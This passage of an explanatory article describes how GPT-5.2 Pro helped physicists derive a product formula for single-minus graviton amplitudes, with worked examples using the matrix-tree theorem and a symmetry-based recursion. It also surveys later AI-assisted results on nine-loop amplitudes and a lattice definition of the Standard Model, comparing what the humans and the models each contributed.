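Each line joins two gravitons u and v. Removing it splits the tree into a group A that contains u and a group B that contains v. Their total weights are Ω_A and Ω_B, and their average slopes are z̃_A and z̃_B. The right side is positive, so at least one term on the left must be positive, and V is zero. If the tree is a single chain, this is the weighted-variance identity from the gluon proof, multiplied by the sum of the ω's. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* mentions the version for trees without writing it down, but the chat contains the identity and a proof.

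This left V̄, which was still a sum over a huge number of trees. The physicists told the model to simplify it with the matrix-tree theorem, which the model had brought up in its second answer. The model replied that the theorem didn't apply because it needs a fixed weight for each line, and here whether a line is allowed depends on the rest of the tree. The published paper makes the same point in a footnote.

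The physicists then asked whether an extra condition would help, and suggested "a particular ordering" of the slopes. In just under twenty minutes, the model found a condition that works. Exactly one outgoing graviton must have a slope above the weighted average z̃ₙ, and all the others must have slopes below it.

Suppose we number the outgoing gravitons by increasing slope, so that the outlier is graviton n − 1. A group's average is below z̃ₙ if the group leaves out the outlier and above z̃ₙ if it includes the outlier, unless it contains all the outgoing gravitons. So to test a line, we only need to know which side the outlier is on. V̄ allows the line if the end with the larger label is on the outlier's side. In the trees that survive, the labels rise along every path to the outlier.

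For example, take four gravitons with the λ̃'s

(1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 5) and (−3, −6).

The outgoing slopes are 0, 1 and 5, and their average is 2, so graviton 3 is the outlier. The bracket sizes are |[12]| = 1, |[13]| = 5 and |[23]| = 4.

| Lines in the tree | Terms in the identity | Product of brackets | Contribution to V̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 6 and 36 | 1 × 4 | 4 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 30 and 12 | 5 × 4 | 20 |
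| 1–2 and 1–3 | −3 and 45 | 1 × 5 | 0 |

The terms in the identity add up to 42 for every tree. None of the trees has two negative terms, so V is zero. The last tree has one negative term, so V̄ excludes it, and the stripped amplitude is 24.

### What the matrix-tree theorem does

The matrix-tree theorem, which goes back to Gustav Kirchhoff's work on electrical circuits, turns a sum over trees into a determinant. Give the lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 the weights a, b and c. Then write a matrix with one row and one column for each point. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights of the lines at that point, and each other entry is minus the weight of the line between the two points. If we delete the last row and column, the remaining rows are (a + b, −a) and (−a, a + c), and the determinant is

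(a + b)(a + c) − a² = ab + ac + bc,

with one term for each of the three trees. In the example, this is 5 + 4 + 20 = 29, which is too large because it includes the forbidden tree.

The directed version of the theorem replaces the lines with arrows and counts only the trees whose arrows all lead to a chosen point. Here the arrows go from smaller labels to larger ones and lead to the outlier. A diagonal entry now includes only the arrows that leave its point, and a missing arrow contributes zero. The two rows become (a + b, −a) and (0, c), and the determinant is (a + b)c = 6 × 4 = 24.

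For any number of gravitons, all the entries below the diagonal are zero, so the determinant is simply the product of the diagonal entries:

M₁₂…ₙ = product over i from 1 to n − 2 of ( |[i, i+1]| + … + |[i, n−1]| ).

Five gravitons have a general formula with 44 terms, which reduces to

M₁₂₃₄₅ = (|[12]| + |[13]| + |[14]|)(|[23]| + |[24]|) |[34]|.

For ten gravitons, 40,320 trees survive, and the product has eight factors.

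The theorem isn't needed once one has the outlier condition, although OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) calls it "a beautiful and surprising technique". Finding the condition was the harder part. Under it, each outgoing graviton except the outlier has to connect to one graviton with a larger label, which can be any of them. Every combination of these connections gives a valid tree, because the labels keep rising until they reach the outlier. Multiplying out the product gives exactly these combinations.

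The condition is also restrictive. With three outgoing gravitons, either only one slope is above the average or only one is below it, and a mirror-image formula covers the second case. With four, two slopes can be above the average and two below, and then neither formula applies.

### From the draft to the paper

Next, the physicists asked the model to redo the whole gluon paper with gravitons in place of gluons. They told it to mark doubtful steps in red and to leave the introduction for later. The first draft took 37 minutes, and a shorter version that went straight to the outlier region took another 18. Much of the wording survives in the published paper, including "planar gravitational form factor". "Planar" is left over from the gluon paper and doesn't fit particles that have no ordering.

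The draft also contained a mistake in the factor that multiplies the stripped amplitude. If we stretch a plus graviton's λ by a factor t and shrink its λ̃ by the same factor, its momentum stays the same and the amplitude must shrink by a factor of t⁴. The graviton's delta function accounts for one power of t, so the prefactor has to account for three. The model had squared the gluon prefactor, which gives only two. The mistake didn't affect the product formula, and the published paper has the correct third power.

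The largest addition is a second derivation, based on an infinite-dimensional symmetry called Lw₁₊∞. Penrose solved the classical equations of self-dual gravity in the 1970s, and this symmetry generates his solutions. For amplitudes, it leads to a rule that adds one graviton, s, at a time:

M(with s) = ½ × sum over i of |[si]| × M(without s, after adding λ̃ₛ to λ̃ᵢ).

We can try this on the four gravitons above, with graviton 1 as the new one. Without it, the amplitude is |[23]|. Adding λ̃₁ to λ̃₂ makes this 9, adding it to λ̃₃ makes it 3, and adding it to λ̃₄ leaves it at 4. The brackets of graviton 1 with the other three have sizes 1, 5 and 6, so

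M₁₂₃₄ = ½ (1 × 9 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 4) = 24,

as before.

This derivation assumes that the rule, which physicists knew from amplitudes with two minus gravitons, also holds for those with one, and that the amplitude varies smoothly throughout the region. The derivation with trees needs neither assumption, so the agreement between the two derivations is a useful check.

OpenAI says the connection with the symmetry came out of further interaction with GPT-5.2 Pro, which isn't in the published chat. The physicists may well have suggested it, because Guevara and two other colleagues had used the same rule in 2025 to generate the two-minus amplitudes. The published introduction is also new, and presents the puzzle of how amplitudes that supposedly vanish for more than three gravitons could encode Penrose's rich set of solutions. This is the same puzzle as in self-dual Yang–Mills theory.

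According to OpenAI's announcement, which Lupsasca wrote, much of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up the results. He estimates that the extension would have taken human authors "considerable time". It would probably have taken them less time than the gluon problem, since they had a finished paper to follow and expected the same steps to work.

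### What the chat suggests about the gluon sessions

The graviton chat is the best available evidence of how the physicists worked with GPT-5.2 Pro, but it is only indirect evidence of what happened in the earlier sessions. In it, the model found a useful region of momenta after someone asked for one and gave a vague hint. That fits Lupsasca's recollection that the model came up with R₁.

But by then the physicists had learned that restricting the momenta can turn a long formula into a product, so they knew to ask about it. The model also had the gluon paper, which included R₁ and a complete proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had failed to prove the gluon formula, but now it proved a more complicated one by following the gluon proof step by step. The example apparently helped a lot, so the chat probably makes the model look more capable than it was when it started on gluons.

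The chat isn't a complete record of the graviton project either. A note in the middle says it was branched from an earlier conversation called "GR FROM SCRATCH". ChatGPT users can branch a conversation to try a different continuation, so there may have been other attempts that failed. The paper says that an internal OpenAI model, along with GPT-5.2 Pro, played "a significant role at all stages", but the announcement doesn't mention the internal model.

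### Nine loops

In September 2026, Claude calculated a nine-loop amplitude in planar N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, one loop beyond the human record. "Planar" means that the calculation includes only diagrams that can be drawn without crossing lines. Lance Dixon, who taught in his lectures that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish, checked the result. Press reports give conflicting figures for the cost.

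The gluon problem began when three physicists doubted the textbook claim that single-minus amplitudes are zero. For the later problem, the existing human record made nine loops the obvious next goal. The nine-loop calculation is harder than anything in the gluon paper, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can tell which questions are worth asking.

### The Standard Model on a lattice

Craig, who had praised the gluon preprint in February, took on a different kind of problem. The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating the interactions as small corrections, as they do when they add loops to a tree amplitude. This doesn't work when the interactions are large, as they are between the quarks and gluons inside a proton, whose motion and interactions produce most of its mass.

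The alternative is to replace continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points, and calculate the interactions in full. Physicists have obtained the proton's mass this way, but they have had no lattice definition of the complete Standard Model. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), the obstacle is that the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, but the most natural way to put a left-handed particle on a lattice also produces an unwanted right-handed partner. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a method, called overlap fermions, that keeps only the left-handed particle. The method leaves a phase, a complex number of size one, to be fixed, and for more than 25 years nobody knew how to fix it for the full Standard Model.

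Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every required case. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, and a preprint followed in October. OpenAI published Craig's account on 15 November as the first guest post on its science blog. A researcher quoted in 智东西's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026) likewise said that the human set the direction, while Astra compared finer and coarser lattices to work out corrections and advance the proof.

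### Who did what

| | Gluons, February | Gravitons, March | Lattice, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the problem | Guevara, Skinner and Strominger | The same group | Craig |
| Supplied the starting point | Guevara's formulas and the recursion | The gluon paper, the gravity recursion and the soft theorem | Craig's strategy, built on earlier lattice methods |
| Found the key idea | GPT-5.2 Pro, in exchanges with the physicists | GPT-5.2 Pro, after a hint | Craig, for the strategy |
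| Produced the proof | An internal model | GPT-5.2 Pro, following the gluon proof | GPT-6 Astra, in the lead |
| Status of the result | Checked by the physicists and partly by others | Derived in two ways by the same group | A candidate definition |

The clearest change is in who can use the model that produced the proof. The February proof came from an internal model that outsiders couldn't use, but Craig's proof in November came from one that OpenAI had said it would make available to ChatGPT users on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Other physicists can therefore try the same approach on their own problems, although Craig, as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, may have had more help or computing time than they would get.

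In all three cases the physicists still chose the problem and did a good deal of preparation. Craig's strategy turned an open question into something Astra could try to prove, much as Guevara's recursion had done for the earlier models.

Craig's construction, however, is harder to check than the gluon and graviton formulas, which anyone can test by putting in a few numbers and comparing the results with the recursion. A definition of the Standard Model has no short formula to test this way. If the construction fails in just one of the cases it has to cover, a reader may have to go through the whole proof to find out.
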